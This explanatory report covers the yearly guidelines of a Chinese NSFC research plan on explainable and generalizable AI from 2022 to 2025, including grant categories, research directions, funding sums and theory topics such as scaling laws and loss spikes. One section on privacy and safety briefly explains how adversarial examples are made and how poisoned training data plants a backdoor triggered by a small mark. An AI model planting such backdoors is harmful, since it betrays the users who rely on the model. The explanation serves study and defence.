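# Annual Project Guidelines of the NSFC Research Plan on Explainable and Generalizable AI, 2022 to 2026

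## What the Plan is and how to read its yearly guideline

The Major Research Plan on Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation AI Methods ("the Plan", in Chinese 可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划) is a Chinese state programme for basic research on artificial intelligence, run by the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC). Every year from 2022 to 2026, NSFC has published a guideline (项目指南) for the Plan, a document of about ten pages that sets out the topics open for funding, the types of grant, the funding available and the rules for applicants. The guidelines are in Chinese, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the 2023 and 2025 guidelines into English.

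NSFC funds most of the competitive basic research in China. It sits under the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to CSET's preface to NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). Xinhua's *China's science foundation ups research budget to 33b yuan* (2022) puts NSFC's budget for 2022, the year of the Plan's first call, at 33 billion yuan (5.2 billion dollars). The Plan is tiny by comparison, as its 2022 call totals about 44 million yuan at most, spread over several years.

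### One goal, many separate grants

A Major Research Plan (重大研究计划) funds separate projects that are meant to contribute to a shared goal, unlike ordinary NSFC grants, where scientists propose their own topics and nobody expects the results to fit together. NSFC sets the goal and a few core questions, which stay the same from call to call, and announces each year which topics it wants. It calls the selected projects a "project cluster" (项目集群). An Expert Steering Group guides the cluster, alongside a Management Work Group. Applicants still write their own title, aims, methods and budget, so NSFC has far more control over the subject of the work than over how it is done.

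A Major Research Plan is easy to confuse with NSFC's Major Program (重大项目). In NSFC's *国家自然科学基金委员会关于发布国家自然科学基金“十四五”第二批重大项目指南及申请注意事项的通告* (2022), a call for Major Program applications, each grant funds a single five-year project with at most five sub-projects. NSFC accepts only applications for the whole project, so the team plans its parts together before applying. In a Major Research Plan, NSFC chooses projects one by one, in different years, from teams that may not know each other. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists 17 Major Research Plans with calls open in January 2026, including this one.

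The Plan is also separate from the Ministry of Science and Technology's much larger "New Generation AI" programme. The ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) set aside 472 million yuan for that programme in a single year.

NSFC does not state in its 2022, 2023, 2025 or 2026 guidelines when it approved the Plan, how long the Plan will last, what its total cost will be or who heads the steering group. Searches turned up no other source for any of these facts.

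The Plan lasts at least seven years, judging by its grant periods. Research under the 2022 call began on 1 January 2023, and the grants in NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) end on 31 December 2029. The four-year grants of the 2025 call end on the same day. NSFC cut the grants of the 2026 call to three years, possibly because the whole Plan has a fixed closing date, but this is a guess from the dates.

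### The objective and the three core questions

NSFC opens each guideline by saying that the Plan is meant to serve major national needs in AI, train researchers, and support China's position in "the new round of international competition" in science and technology. The Chinese phrase for that position is 主导地位 in every year's guideline, including *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告*, the Chinese text of the 2023 call. Only the English wording changed, from "leading" in the 2023 translation to "dominant" in the 2025 one. National standing is not among the principles by which NSFC selects projects, so the opening statement is better read as a justification for the budget than as a test for applicants.

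The scientific objective responds to three weaknesses of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. These networks have poor robustness, so a small change in the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can flip the output. They also have poor explainability, which means it is hard to say why a network gave a particular answer. Finally, they depend heavily on data. NSFC wants researchers to find the basic principles of machine learning, develop methods without these weaknesses, and promote the use of AI in the sciences. Three core questions follow from these aims, and all five guidelines repeat them almost word for word.

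*The basic principles of deep learning.* Engineers set a network's hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step, before training starts. Existing theory does not explain well how the results depend on them. NSFC asks for an account of that dependence and for three kinds of theory. Approximation theory studies how closely a network of a given size can match the function it is supposed to learn. Generalization error analysis studies how much worse a trained network does on new data than on its training data. Convergence theory studies whether training settles on a solution and how fast. Together they would account for most of a trained network's error, which can arise because the network is too small for the task, was trained on too few examples, or ended training at a poor solution.

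*New methods that combine rules with learning.* A rule here is something people already know and can write down, such as a law of physics or a step of logical inference. NSFC wants methods that are accurate, explainable and generalizable and that do not need large amounts of hand-labelled data. It does not explain why rules should help, but a model with a conservation law built in does not have to learn the law from examples, and a scientist can check its output against the law. This question also covers the databases and training platforms that such methods need.

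*Applications in science* covers new physical models and algorithms, open-source scientific databases and model libraries, and demonstrations on hard scientific problems. Such work is usually called AI for Science, the use of machine learning on problems in physics, chemistry, biology, materials and engineering. Because this is a core question in its own right, a project that applies AI to combustion, for example, can meet the Plan's aims without adding to the theory of deep learning.

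The word "safety" (安全) does not appear in the objective or the core questions. Robustness and explainability are important to people who work on AI safety, but privacy protection and defence against deliberate attacks have no fixed place in the Plan. Such topics can enter only through the yearly list of directions, and they can be dropped from later lists.

### What "explainable" and "generalizable" translate

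可解释 can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", which English-speaking researchers often distinguish. They call a model "interpretable" if a person can follow how it works, and "explainable" if it comes with an account of its decisions, which may be produced afterwards. CSET chose "explainable" in both its translations and noted the alternative in each, while NYU Shanghai chose "interpretable" for the same Plan.

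The best clue to what NSFC had in mind is a paragraph that appears only in the first guideline, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022). According to that paragraph, the Plan aims to end the "black box" state of deep learning by fusing rules with learning, which means building models that are intelligible from the start. This is quite different from what AI safety researchers usually call interpretability, which takes a finished model and tries to work out what its internal parts do, although research on the principles of deep learning could overlap with it.

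The term 可通用, "generalizable", needs similar care. In a note to NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023), CSET points out that 通用 also appears in 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The same paragraph of the 2022 guideline describes a more modest aim, a general system of methods that would work across different fields and settings, with speech, images and video as the examples. That aim may have seemed more ambitious in 2022 than it does now, but it would be a mistake to read the Plan's name as declaring an AGI project because of the shared word.

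### The three kinds of grant

NSFC distributes the money through three categories of project. 2025 was the only year it offered all three, so that year's sums best show their relative size.

| Category | Years offered | What NSFC looks for | Direct costs per project in 2025 | Partner institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivation project (培育项目) | 2022–2025 | Exploratory work on a novel topic | about 400,000 yuan | up to 2 |
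| Key support project (重点支持项目) | 2022–2026 | Established results that can advance the Plan's objective in theory and key technologies | about 3 million yuan | up to 2 |
| Integration project (集成项目) | 2025–2026 | A direction with significant application value and a good research basis | 8 to 12 million yuan | up to 4 |

CSET translated the same term, 培育项目, as "Fostered Projects" in 2023 and "Cultivation Projects" in 2025. An integration project combines several lines of work to produce a specified deliverable.

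The definitions have changed slightly over the years, each time favouring applicants with earlier work to build on. In 2022 and 2023 a cultivation project only had to be exploratory and novel. From NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* (2024) onwards, it also needed a good foundation of earlier research. In 2023 NSFC added a requirement that key support projects have a basis in "industry, academia, research institutes, and users" (产学研用), a stock phrase in Chinese science policy for research that has partners or customers outside the university.

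Other Major Research Plans use the same categories, and a plan does not have to open all of them every year. A notice from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA) to its staff, *关于组织国家自然科学基金委“可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法”、“多物理场高效飞行科学基础与调控机理”等重大研究计划项目申报的通知*, covers the 2024 calls of this Plan and of another on high-efficiency flight. It lists integration projects at about 12 million yuan each but states that the AI Plan would fund none that year.

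### From the objective to the application form

After the opening paragraph, every guideline has six parts in the same order: scientific objective, core questions, research directions, selection principles, funding plan and application rules. Nearly everything that changes from year to year is in the research directions and the funding plan, so somebody who has read one guideline can skip most of the next.

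A direction is one numbered research topic, with a title and a paragraph of description, under one of the project categories. Each application must state which direction it addresses. In 2022, NSFC introduced the key support directions as suggestions, "including but not limited to" those on the list, and let cultivation applicants address only part of a direction. From 2023 on, the guidelines drop the phrase "including but not limited to" for key support projects. Some descriptions name phenomena to study and leave the rest to the applicant, while others set clear thresholds, usually with the words 不少于 ("no fewer than").

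NSFC invites proposals on each direction in a guideline but does not promise to fund a project on it. In 2025 it listed nine directions for key support projects and planned about six grants; in 2026 it listed seven and planned about five. Some directions must therefore have gone without a project, so the number of directions on a topic is a better measure of NSFC's interest than of its funding. For integration projects, however, NSFC planned about as many grants as directions in both years.

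In selecting projects, NSFC encourages basic and interdisciplinary work and gives priority to original research and to projects that develop new AI methods or promote their use in science. Larger projects must contribute directly to the Plan's overall objective.

In the funding plan, NSFC gives an approximate number of projects for each category, the sum per project and the exact dates of the research. The year in a guideline's title is the year of the call, and the research begins on 1 January of the following year. The sums are direct costs (直接费用), which CSET's notes to the 2023 guideline define as equipment, operating expenses and labour. They exclude the university's or institute's overheads, so a project costs the state somewhat more than the printed figure.

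### Who may apply, and what grant holders owe

The rules for applicants have hardly changed since 2022. Applicants must have experience of basic research projects and hold a senior professional title, which at a Chinese university means roughly associate professor or above. Postdoctoral researchers and students may not apply. This is stricter than the Ministry of Science and Technology's own AI programme, which accepted a doctorate in place of the title in 2022.

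The applicant must also belong to a host institution (依托单位), which is a university, research institute or other organisation that does research in China and has registered with NSFC. A scientist at an unregistered company therefore cannot lead a project. The host checks the application, submits it and later supervises the project. Given the limits on partners, a cultivation or key support project can involve at most three institutions, and an integration project at most five. An integration project can have at most nine main participants, all of whom must actually contribute. This condition is presumably meant to prevent well-known researchers from signing on without doing any of the work.

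NSFC's general rules also limit how many projects a scientist can have. *国家自然科学基金委员会关于发布“十四五”第一批重大项目指南及申请注意事项的通告* (2021) limited scientists with senior titles to two projects in total, counting both applications and current projects, across most of the foundation's grant types. Cultivation and key support projects counted towards this limit but integration projects did not, which made integration projects attractive to senior scientists who had already reached it. The Plan's guidelines only refer applicants to the general rules of the year, so the exemption may have changed since.

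Applicants who already have related projects under other state programmes must explain how the new one differs. They have little time to write the application, with about six weeks between the notice and the deadline in 2023 and about eight in 2025.

Once funded, project leaders must follow the Plan's rules on managing and sharing data, and consider how their project and the others can support each other. NSFC holds a conference for the whole cluster of projects every year, and attendance is compulsory.

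## The 2022 and 2023 guidelines: deep learning theory, privacy and scientific computing

The Plan was approved in 2021, according to an article by NSFC staff on the foundation's Department of Interdisciplinary Sciences, which runs the Plan. The guidelines do not mention the approval. The department has a division for artificial intelligence, but applications under the Plan go to its division for mathematics, physics and chemistry. The article describes the Plan as developing AI methods "in combination with physical models", a phrase that does not appear in the guidelines' opening statement. This background helps explain why so much of the first two calls concerns equations and molecules.

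| | 2022 call | 2023 call |
|---|---|---|
| Application window | 16–23 June 2022 | 8–15 May 2023 |
| Cultivation directions | 6 | 10 |
| Cultivation projects planned | 20–25, about 800,000 yuan each, 3 years | 25–30, same sum and length |
| Key support directions | 6 | 8 |
| Key support projects planned | 6–8, about 3 million yuan each, 4 years | 6–8, same sum and length |
| Implied total | 34–44 million yuan | 38–48 million yuan |

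The first guideline, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, contains the paragraph on ending "black box" deep learning that NSFC dropped from later guidelines. NSFC also criticized deep learning there for needing too much computing power and for being vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Neither criticism appears in the Plan's objective or core questions.

### The theory of deep learning

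The first cultivation direction on the 2022 list is representation and generalization theory. Generalization theory tries to limit the gap R − R̂, where R is a network's average error on new data and R̂ is its average error on its n training examples. Classical limits grow roughly as √(p/n), where p is the number of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so they are too large to be useful once a network has more weights than examples. Many such networks still do well on new data, and the classical theory cannot explain why. NSFC wanted a theory of the gap for five kinds of network, including the transformer, the design behind most language models, and it wanted the theory tested on real datasets.

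The same direction covers approximation theory, where the main obstacle is the number of variables. Recording a function of d variables at ten points along each axis takes 10^d values, which is far too many for an image with hundreds of pixels. For certain classes of function, however, mathematicians can prove that a network with m neurons reaches an error of order 1/√m whatever the value of d. The "high-dimensional function space theory" in the guideline is an attempt to identify which functions belong to such classes.

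A second theoretical direction concerns training. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network is on its training data. It depends on every weight, so researchers picture it as a landscape with as many dimensions as the network has weights, and training moves downhill. The ground is level at a critical point, which may be the bottom of a valley or a pass where training can stall. NSFC asked how these points are distributed, how the critical points of a small network reappear in the landscape of a larger one, and whether the low points connect, so that the weights could move from one good solution to another without raising the loss.

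Some items in this direction are narrow enough to read like the interests of particular research groups. One is training based on the maximum principle, a tool from control theory. Another is the link between encoder-decoder networks and the Mori–Zwanzig method, which physicists use to describe a few variables of a system while treating the rest as memory and noise.

In 2023 NSFC kept both directions but moved them closer to practice. It changed "training dynamics" to "training methods" and asked for faster algorithms and usable tools. In the representation direction, it dropped approximation from the description but kept it in the core questions, and added the theory of pre-training and fine-tuning, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset and then from a small specific one. Three of the ten cultivation directions mention diffusion models, which generate images or other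 data by removing noise step by step; none did in 2022. The notice is dated 31 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, but does not contain the term "large model" (大模型).

### Differential equations, symbols and molecules

Differential equations describe how quantities such as heat, pressure or electric fields change in space and time. In a forward problem, the equation and the starting conditions are known, and the task is to compute what happens. In an inverse problem, one has measurements and looks for their cause, such as the structure of the rock beneath a seismic sensor. Conventional software divides space into a grid and solves the equation again for every new set of conditions. A learned solver can instead approximate the solution operator, the rule that turns any set of conditions into its solution. Training it on many solved cases takes a lot of computation, but it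 can then produce an answer to a new case in one pass.

But nobody can be sure how wrong that answer is. In 2023, NSFC added a key support direction on combining classical and AI solvers, citing the "uncontrollability" of AI methods' errors as a reason. It asked for algorithms with a stable order of convergence, which most learned solvers don't guarantee. In a second-order method, for instance, halving the grid spacing cuts the error to about a quarter, so an engineer can choose the accuracy in advance.

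The direction on joining data-driven and knowledge-driven AI is the closest to the Plan's original idea of fusing rules with learning. Symbolic computing works on explicit facts and rules, such as "every enzyme is a catalyst", and can show each step of an inference, but people have to write the rules. Neural networks find patterns without written rules but cannot show their steps. NSFC wanted systems that combine the two approaches, including pre-trained models with knowledge built in, and ways to extract knowledge that a text only implies. The description changed little in 2023, mainly in the last clause, where "explore applications" in different settings became "solve application problems".

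Scientific computing had one cultivation direction and two key support directions in 2022. The hardest problem among them is modelling the behaviour of many electrons at once. The Schrödinger equation for N electrons has 3N spatial coordinates, so a water molecule, with ten electrons, needs 30. Neural networks may be able to represent solutions that are too large to store on a grid. Researchers can also train a network on a limited number of accurate quantum calculations and use it to predict the forces between atoms in a much larger simulation. NSFC asked for both kinds of work, and for "coarse-grained" simulations that treat a group of atoms as one particle.

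### The larger grants and their numerical targets

The key support directions of 2022 included a computing platform for molecules and atoms, engine combustion, geometric design, data management, privacy and a general framework for different types of data. The combustion direction was meant for aerospace engines, and NSFC specifically mentioned turbulence in supersonic combustion, the process that powers scramjets. The geometric design direction addressed a defect of industrial software, which is that engineers draw a part in one program and test its physical behaviour in another.

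A few directions in each year came with numbers.

| Year | Key support direction | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | General framework for complex data | At least 10,000 times fewer samples at equal accuracy; at least 3 types of data |
| 2022 | Management of unstructured data | At least 3 levels of granularity |
| 2022 | Privacy-preserving computation | Accuracy loss of at most 1% when releasing anonymized data |
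| 2023 | Design of large biological molecules | Experiment time cut by at least 50%; at least 3 new medical proteins |

NSFC names no dataset or existing model to measure the 10,000-fold target against, and the difficulty depends on what counts as a sample. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has about 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. Dividing by 10,000 leaves 128 images, so at least 872 categories would have no example. A network could not meet the target by learning only from those images. It would also need other information, such as written descriptions of the categories, which may be why NSFC attached the number to a direction on combining types of data.

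If only labelled images count, however, a model had arguably met the target before the call opened. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matched a well-known older network on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images. But it had first trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, about 300 times as many as the older network used. An applicant could therefore honestly promise the 10,000-fold cut while proposing a quite modest advance.

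The 1% target is better defined because it is tied to a legal standard. NSFC required the released data to meet the anonymization rules of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which came into force in November 2021. Under that law, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify a person from them or restore the original. Removing names is not enough, because a rare combination of age, district and illness can still identify a patient. Blurring such details protects the patient but also removes information that a model could learn from, and the accuracy of a model trained on the blurred data must still be within 1% of that of a model trained on the originals. However, NSFC does not say whether it means one percentage point or 1% of the original accuracy.

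It is also unclear what happens to a team that misses its numerical target. In their review of the 2023 round, NSFC staff write that the department judges proposals by "scientific value" rather than "completion of indicators", and in the article on the department, it promises to tolerate failure in risky projects. Both remarks are mainly part of a campaign against counting papers and academic titles, so they do not show that NSFC would ignore a missed technical target. But they make compliance with the targets, which a derivative proposal could also offer, a poor guide to which proposals won.

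### What entered, left and moved in 2023

The 2023 list of cultivation directions has three new subjects. The first is brain-inspired AI, where NSFC wanted artificial neurons with dendrites, the branches through which a biological neuron receives signals. A standard artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies one simple function to the total, whereas dendrites do some of the computing before a signal reaches the cell body. The second is graph neural networks, which work on networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. They had been one topic in the theory direction and now got their own direction, which targets two known faults. In over-smoothing, too many layers make the network's representations of different items too similar. In over-squashing, information from many distant items has to fit into a small fixed space. The third is biomedicine, with topics ranging from generating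 drug candidates to diagnosing immune diseases early.

The larger grants also included a biology direction, on designing large molecules. Its targets refer to directed evolution, in which a laboratory makes many variants of a protein, keeps the best and repeats. A model that predicts which variants are worth making could save several rounds. The target of three new proteins is easier to verify than a 10,000-fold saving in samples, although NSFC sets no thresholds for the "high" activity, stability and specificity they must have.

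Other new key support directions cover discrete optimization (choosing among separate options, as in timetabling), perception by several cooperating machines, human-computer interaction in specialist fields, scientific databases, and the analysis of spectra and images. Data management continued as a direction on a programming framework for mixed types of data. In the machine perception direction, NSFC still wanted learning from few or no examples but no longer set a numerical requirement for it.

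NSFC dropped both engine combustion and geometric design as directions. Combustion remained only as one of several fields named under scientific computing, until NSFC brought aero-engines back in 2026. In 2023 the department also had an open call under its separate Major Research Plan on high-efficiency flight, which may have given some engine researchers another place to apply.

The microscopic computing platform moved from key support to cultivation, and its description barely changed. In 2022 NSFC wanted teams to "build" methods for optimizing software and hardware together, along with a dedicated computing platform. In 2023 it wanted them to "explore building" these, and the funding fell from 3 million yuan to 800,000. The new requirement that key support projects have ties to industry and users suits a direction like protein design better than one on numerical analysis.

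The 2023 call drew 284 applications for cultivation projects and 34 for key support, according to the NSFC review. NSFC funded 34 cultivation projects and 6 key support projects, or 12% and about 18% of the applications. The Plan was the most popular of the five Major Research Plans for which the department issued calls that year. NSFC funded more cultivation projects than the 25 to 30 it had planned, but the whole round cost 41.76 million yuan, about 8% less than 40 projects would have cost at the advertised sums, so some teams must have received less than the guideline led them to expect. The review has no separate figures for the Plan's first round, but it implies that the department's two Major Research Plans with calls in 2022 together attracted 390 applications.

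### From "safe and reliable AI" to privacy

The 2022 guidelines included a cultivation direction on "safe and reliable next-generation AI" and a key support direction on privacy. In 2023, NSFC replaced both with a single cultivation direction on "privacy-preserving machine learning methods".

| Topic | 2022 cultivation direction | 2023 cultivation direction |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Decentralized and federated learning, cryptography | Secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, zero-knowledge proofs; training, querying and transfer learning on encrypted data |
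| Adversarial examples | Robustness of models; new models and training methods | Analysis, attack, defence and repair |
| Backdoors | Robustness of models; new models and training methods | Analysis, attack, defence and repair |
| Data poisoning | Robustness of models; new models and training methods | Not named |
| Noisy or unfamiliar data | Reliable learning methods | Absent |
| Causal methods | Robust decisions and reliable reasoning | Absent |
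| Interference with models | Absent | Methods of interference, damage and control |

To make an adversarial example, an attacker can work out how the loss L changes with each pixel of an image x and shift every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data, for example to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds images that carry a small mark and a false label, and the finished model works normally except on images with the mark. Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor, because the test images do not have the mark.

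The topics that NSFC removed concern failures that happen without an attacker. A model trained on scans from one hospital's machine may do badly on scans from another, and a model that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them may miss a cow on a beach. Causal methods try to make the model rely on the cow instead of the grass. Removing these topics is arguably a bigger loss for AI safety than omitting data poisoning, which the "etc." after adversarial examples and backdoors could still cover.

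NSFC expanded the work on data protection. The techniques involved keep data private but do not make a model's answers more reliable. In federated learning, hospitals can train a shared model by exchanging updates to its weights while the patient records stay where they are. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, for instance by splitting every number into random-looking shares. Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, so that only the answer is decrypted. It is slow and needs a lot of memory, so in its 2022 key support direction NSFC asked for versions that use less memory. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could show that it ran a calculation correctly without disclosing the data behind it.

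NSFC kept some room for robustness in 2023 by adding "robustness and stability theory" to the direction on generalization, so a mathematician could still propose a project on why small changes in the input disrupt a network's output. But the Chinese word for safety or security, 安全, occurs in the 2023 guideline only as part of the name of secure multi-party computation. The new item on interference is unclear. It may refer to attacks that work through the software framework in which a model runs, or to research on how to disrupt and control models more generally. NSFC gives no reason for any of these changes. The amount a privacy team could apply for also fell, from 3 million yuan in 2022 to 800,000 in 2023.

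### CSET's reading of the 2023 call

English-speaking readers will probably read NSFC's 2023 call in CSET's translation, which opens with a short summary. In it, CSET lists applications of AI in medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics as prominent priorities for the year. This is fair, since about half of the 18 directions apply AI to science or mathematics, although chemistry should also be on the list. The summary omits deep learning theory, which is the subject of the first two cultivation directions, and the privacy direction, which includes work on attacks and defences. Someone looking for Chinese research on AI safety could reasonably conclude from the summary that the call includes none. CSET also did not translate the 2022 guideline, so its readers cannot see that the previous year's call included a broader safety direction.

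The translation is reliable on topics and funding but less so on some of the mathematics. In the direction on differential equations, NSFC asks for 正则性理论, regularity theory, which studies how smooth the solutions of an equation are. CSET translates this as "regularization theory", which is about keeping a model from fitting its data too closely. In the direction on training, CSET translates 记忆灾难 as "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. The Chinese phrase follows the pattern of 维数灾难, the "curse of dimensionality", and more probably means the "curse of memory", the difficulty recurrent networks have in representing and learning links between distant events in a sequence.

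## The 2024 and 2025 guidelines: large models and the first integration projects

The term "large model" first appears in the 2024 guideline, and in 2025 large models were the subject of one of the Plan's biggest grants. NSFC ran the 2024 call much like the two before it, with many small grants and a few mid-sized ones. In 2025 it cut the number and size of the small grants and introduced integration projects.

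| | 2024 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Application window | 15–22 April 2024 | 1–20 March 2025 |
| Cultivation directions | 11 | 5 |
| Cultivation projects planned | about 25, up to 800,000 yuan each, 3 years | about 15, about 400,000 yuan each, 3 years |
| Key support directions | 8 | 9 |
| Key support projects planned | about 6, about 3 million yuan each, 4 years | same number, sum and length |
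| Integration directions | none | 3 |
| Integration projects planned | none | about 3, 8–12 million yuan each, 4 years |
| Implied total | up to 38 million yuan | 48–60 million yuan |

The 2025 guideline came out on 24 January 2025, with total planned funding of 6.7 to 8.3 million dollars at the exchange rate in CSET's translation. The share planned for cultivation projects fell from about half in 2024 to at most an eighth in 2025, when at least half was for the three integration projects.

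Researchers outside mainland China could apply if they had a host institution on the mainland. Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU, 2024), for example, invited its staff to apply to the 2024 call through its research institute in Shenzhen.

### Large models in the 2024 call

The new cultivation direction on large models in *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* is mostly a list of behaviours that researchers had observed but could not fully explain.

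A scaling law is a formula that describes how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. A common form is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it trains on), and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term. Developers use such formulas to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text.

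Emergence means that an ability missing in small models appears in larger ones, sometimes abruptly. An abrupt change can be consistent with the smooth curve of a scaling law. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises from 70% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task jumps from about 3% to 60%.

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models on factual questions. The smallest model answered 16.8% correctly with no examples and 26.1% with 64 examples in the prompt, although its weights stayed the same.

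NSFC also asked why chain of thought works, meaning why models often do better when they write out intermediate steps. One likely reason is that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out more steps lets it do more computation. Another topic was length generalization, for example whether a model that has learned to add ten-digit numbers can add twenty-digit ones. If it can't, it has probably learned patterns specific to the lengths in its training data rather than the general procedure.

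The direction also covers structured state models, an alternative to the transformer. A transformer can use every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. A state model compresses the past into a summary of fixed size, and NSFC wanted to know whether this causes the "curse of memory".

### Data, quantum computing and the larger grants of 2024

Another new cultivation direction was data-centric machine learning, which improves the data instead of the model. NSFC wanted methods for judging data quality, selecting data and setting the mixture. Touvron and colleagues, for instance, took 67% of LLaMA's training text from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and 4.5% from Wikipedia. In a related, more ambitious key support direction, NSFC wanted methods that choose the next data while the model is training.

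Under the quantum machine learning direction, NSFC asked whether quantum computers could learn functions that ordinary computers cannot, or generalize better from the same data. The last cultivation direction was open to any method related to the Plan or to AI for Science, though NSFC preferred new algorithms and models.

Three of the eight key support directions had numerical targets.

| 2024 key support direction | Target |
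|---|---|
| Multimodal foundation model | At least 3 types of data and 7 billion parameters; at least 100 times as much unlabelled or imperfectly labelled data as labelled data |
| Brain-inspired AI | At least 3 mappings between biological and artificial neurons; 3 functions of dendrites |
| Scientific database | At least 1 petabyte from 8 disciplines; links to at least 3 international identifier systems |

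The 7-billion-parameter target was the Plan's first for model size. It was not very demanding, because teams could build on an existing open model instead of training one from scratch. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data is also a weak test by itself, since images can fill it quickly, but NSFC required the data to meet international standards or pass peer review.

The other key support directions covered AI that uses logic and rules, cooperation among learning agents, infrastructure for AI for Science, the data selection mentioned above, and learning from video. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and many image models learn by filling in missing parts of an image. NSFC wanted an equivalent method designed for video.

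### From eleven cultivation directions to five

| 2024 cultivation direction | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| New architectures and pre-training | Kept almost unchanged |
| Representation and generalization theory | Merged into "Basic theory of deep learning" |
| Theory of training algorithms | Merged into "Basic theory of deep learning" |
| Large models | Kept, with multi-step reasoning added |
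| Data-centric machine learning | Kept, now mainly for large models |
| AI for scientific computing | Kept, with nuclear fusion and drug development added |
| Differential equations | Dropped, though "forward and inverse problems" remain under science |
| Graph neural networks | Dropped |
| AI safety problems | Dropped |
| Quantum machine learning | Dropped |
| Open topics | Dropped |

In the merged theory direction, NSFC named four phenomena of training: grokking, edge of stability, loss spikes and condensation.

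In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. Long after its training error has become tiny, it starts to get the new ones right, often suddenly.

At the edge of stability, training steps are about as large as the curvature of the loss allows. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss is roughly λx²/2, where x is the position relative to the bottom. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x, which is closer to the bottom only if λ is less than 2/η. Training often pushes the curvature up to about 2/η and keeps it there, while the loss continues to fall unevenly.

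A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss that later subsides. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) traced such spikes to Adam, the algorithm that trains most transformers. Adam divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients (the slopes of the loss). When the gradients have been small for a while, the average shrinks and the steps grow. If the gradients then rise, the average reacts too slowly and the loss jumps. The team found spikes even on the simple function θ²/2, at learning rates far below the limit for plain gradient descent. Making the average respond faster reduced them.

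This does not explain every spike. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) describes another mechanism involving normalization and weight decay, two common techniques for limiting the size of a network's numbers. According to *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026), the causes depend on how the network is trained.

Condensation is the tendency of neurons in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs, so that a wide network behaves like a narrower one. The survey *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) links it to reasoning through an experiment with four simple arithmetic functions, which can form 16 ordered pairs. A transformer trained on 14 of the pairs was tested on the other two. It only memorized the training data when its initial weights were large, but when they were small it also solved the unseen pairs, and its neurons condensed more. The experiment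 shows a correlation but does not prove that condensation causes the better reasoning.

Xu and colleagues note that other researchers call the same phenomenon "weight clustering" or "alignment". Xu and both colleagues work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and also co-wrote the paper on Adam. NSFC's use of the word "condensation" suggests that whoever drafted the direction knew this group's work, but the guideline does not name its drafters.

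The nine key support directions of 2025 moved further towards applications. Four were in chemistry, biology or medicine, including "virtual cells", computer models that predict how a living cell reacts to a drug or a change in its genes. Geometric design, which was on the 2022 list, returned, and automated theorem proving and agents that learn by acting in a physical environment were new. Only brain-inspired AI still had numerical targets, which were nearly the same as in 2024.

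### The three integration directions

CSET's summary of the 2025 guideline describes the call as funding for "cutting-edge basic research" on large models and on brain-inspired and cognitive AI, along with applications in science. The summary is accurate about the subjects but gives little idea of how the money is divided. Brain-inspired and cognitive AI are two of the nine key support directions, which were to share about six grants of 3 million yuan each. NSFC planned to spend about as much or more on the three integration projects, two of which are largely engineering.

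One direction called for a large model that separates memory from reasoning. An ordinary language model stores facts and reasoning skills together in its weights, so developers cannot easily inspect a fact or change it without affecting other things. Teams had to design a model with a separate memory in several layers, and test the design by training a model from scratch with at least 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. They also had to build datasets of reasoning in ordinary language and of formal theorems, and explain why learning to predict the next token works so well. CSET translates 推理 as "reasoning" in the direction's title but as "inference" in its description, where "inference dataset" means a dataset for teaching a model to reason.

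Researchers had already been working on the idea. *Memory³* (2024) argues that specific knowledge can move out of a model's parameters, because a model without that knowledge can do equally well after retrieving a text that demonstrates it. *ExplicitLM* (Yu, 2025) stores about a million entries in a memory bank as readable text that people can check and edit. This would serve the Plan's aim of explainability quite directly, although seeing which facts a model has doesn't show how it reasons with them. In *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), new facts take effect without retraining, but the system adds its memory to an already trained model, which would not meet NSFC's requirement to train from scratch.

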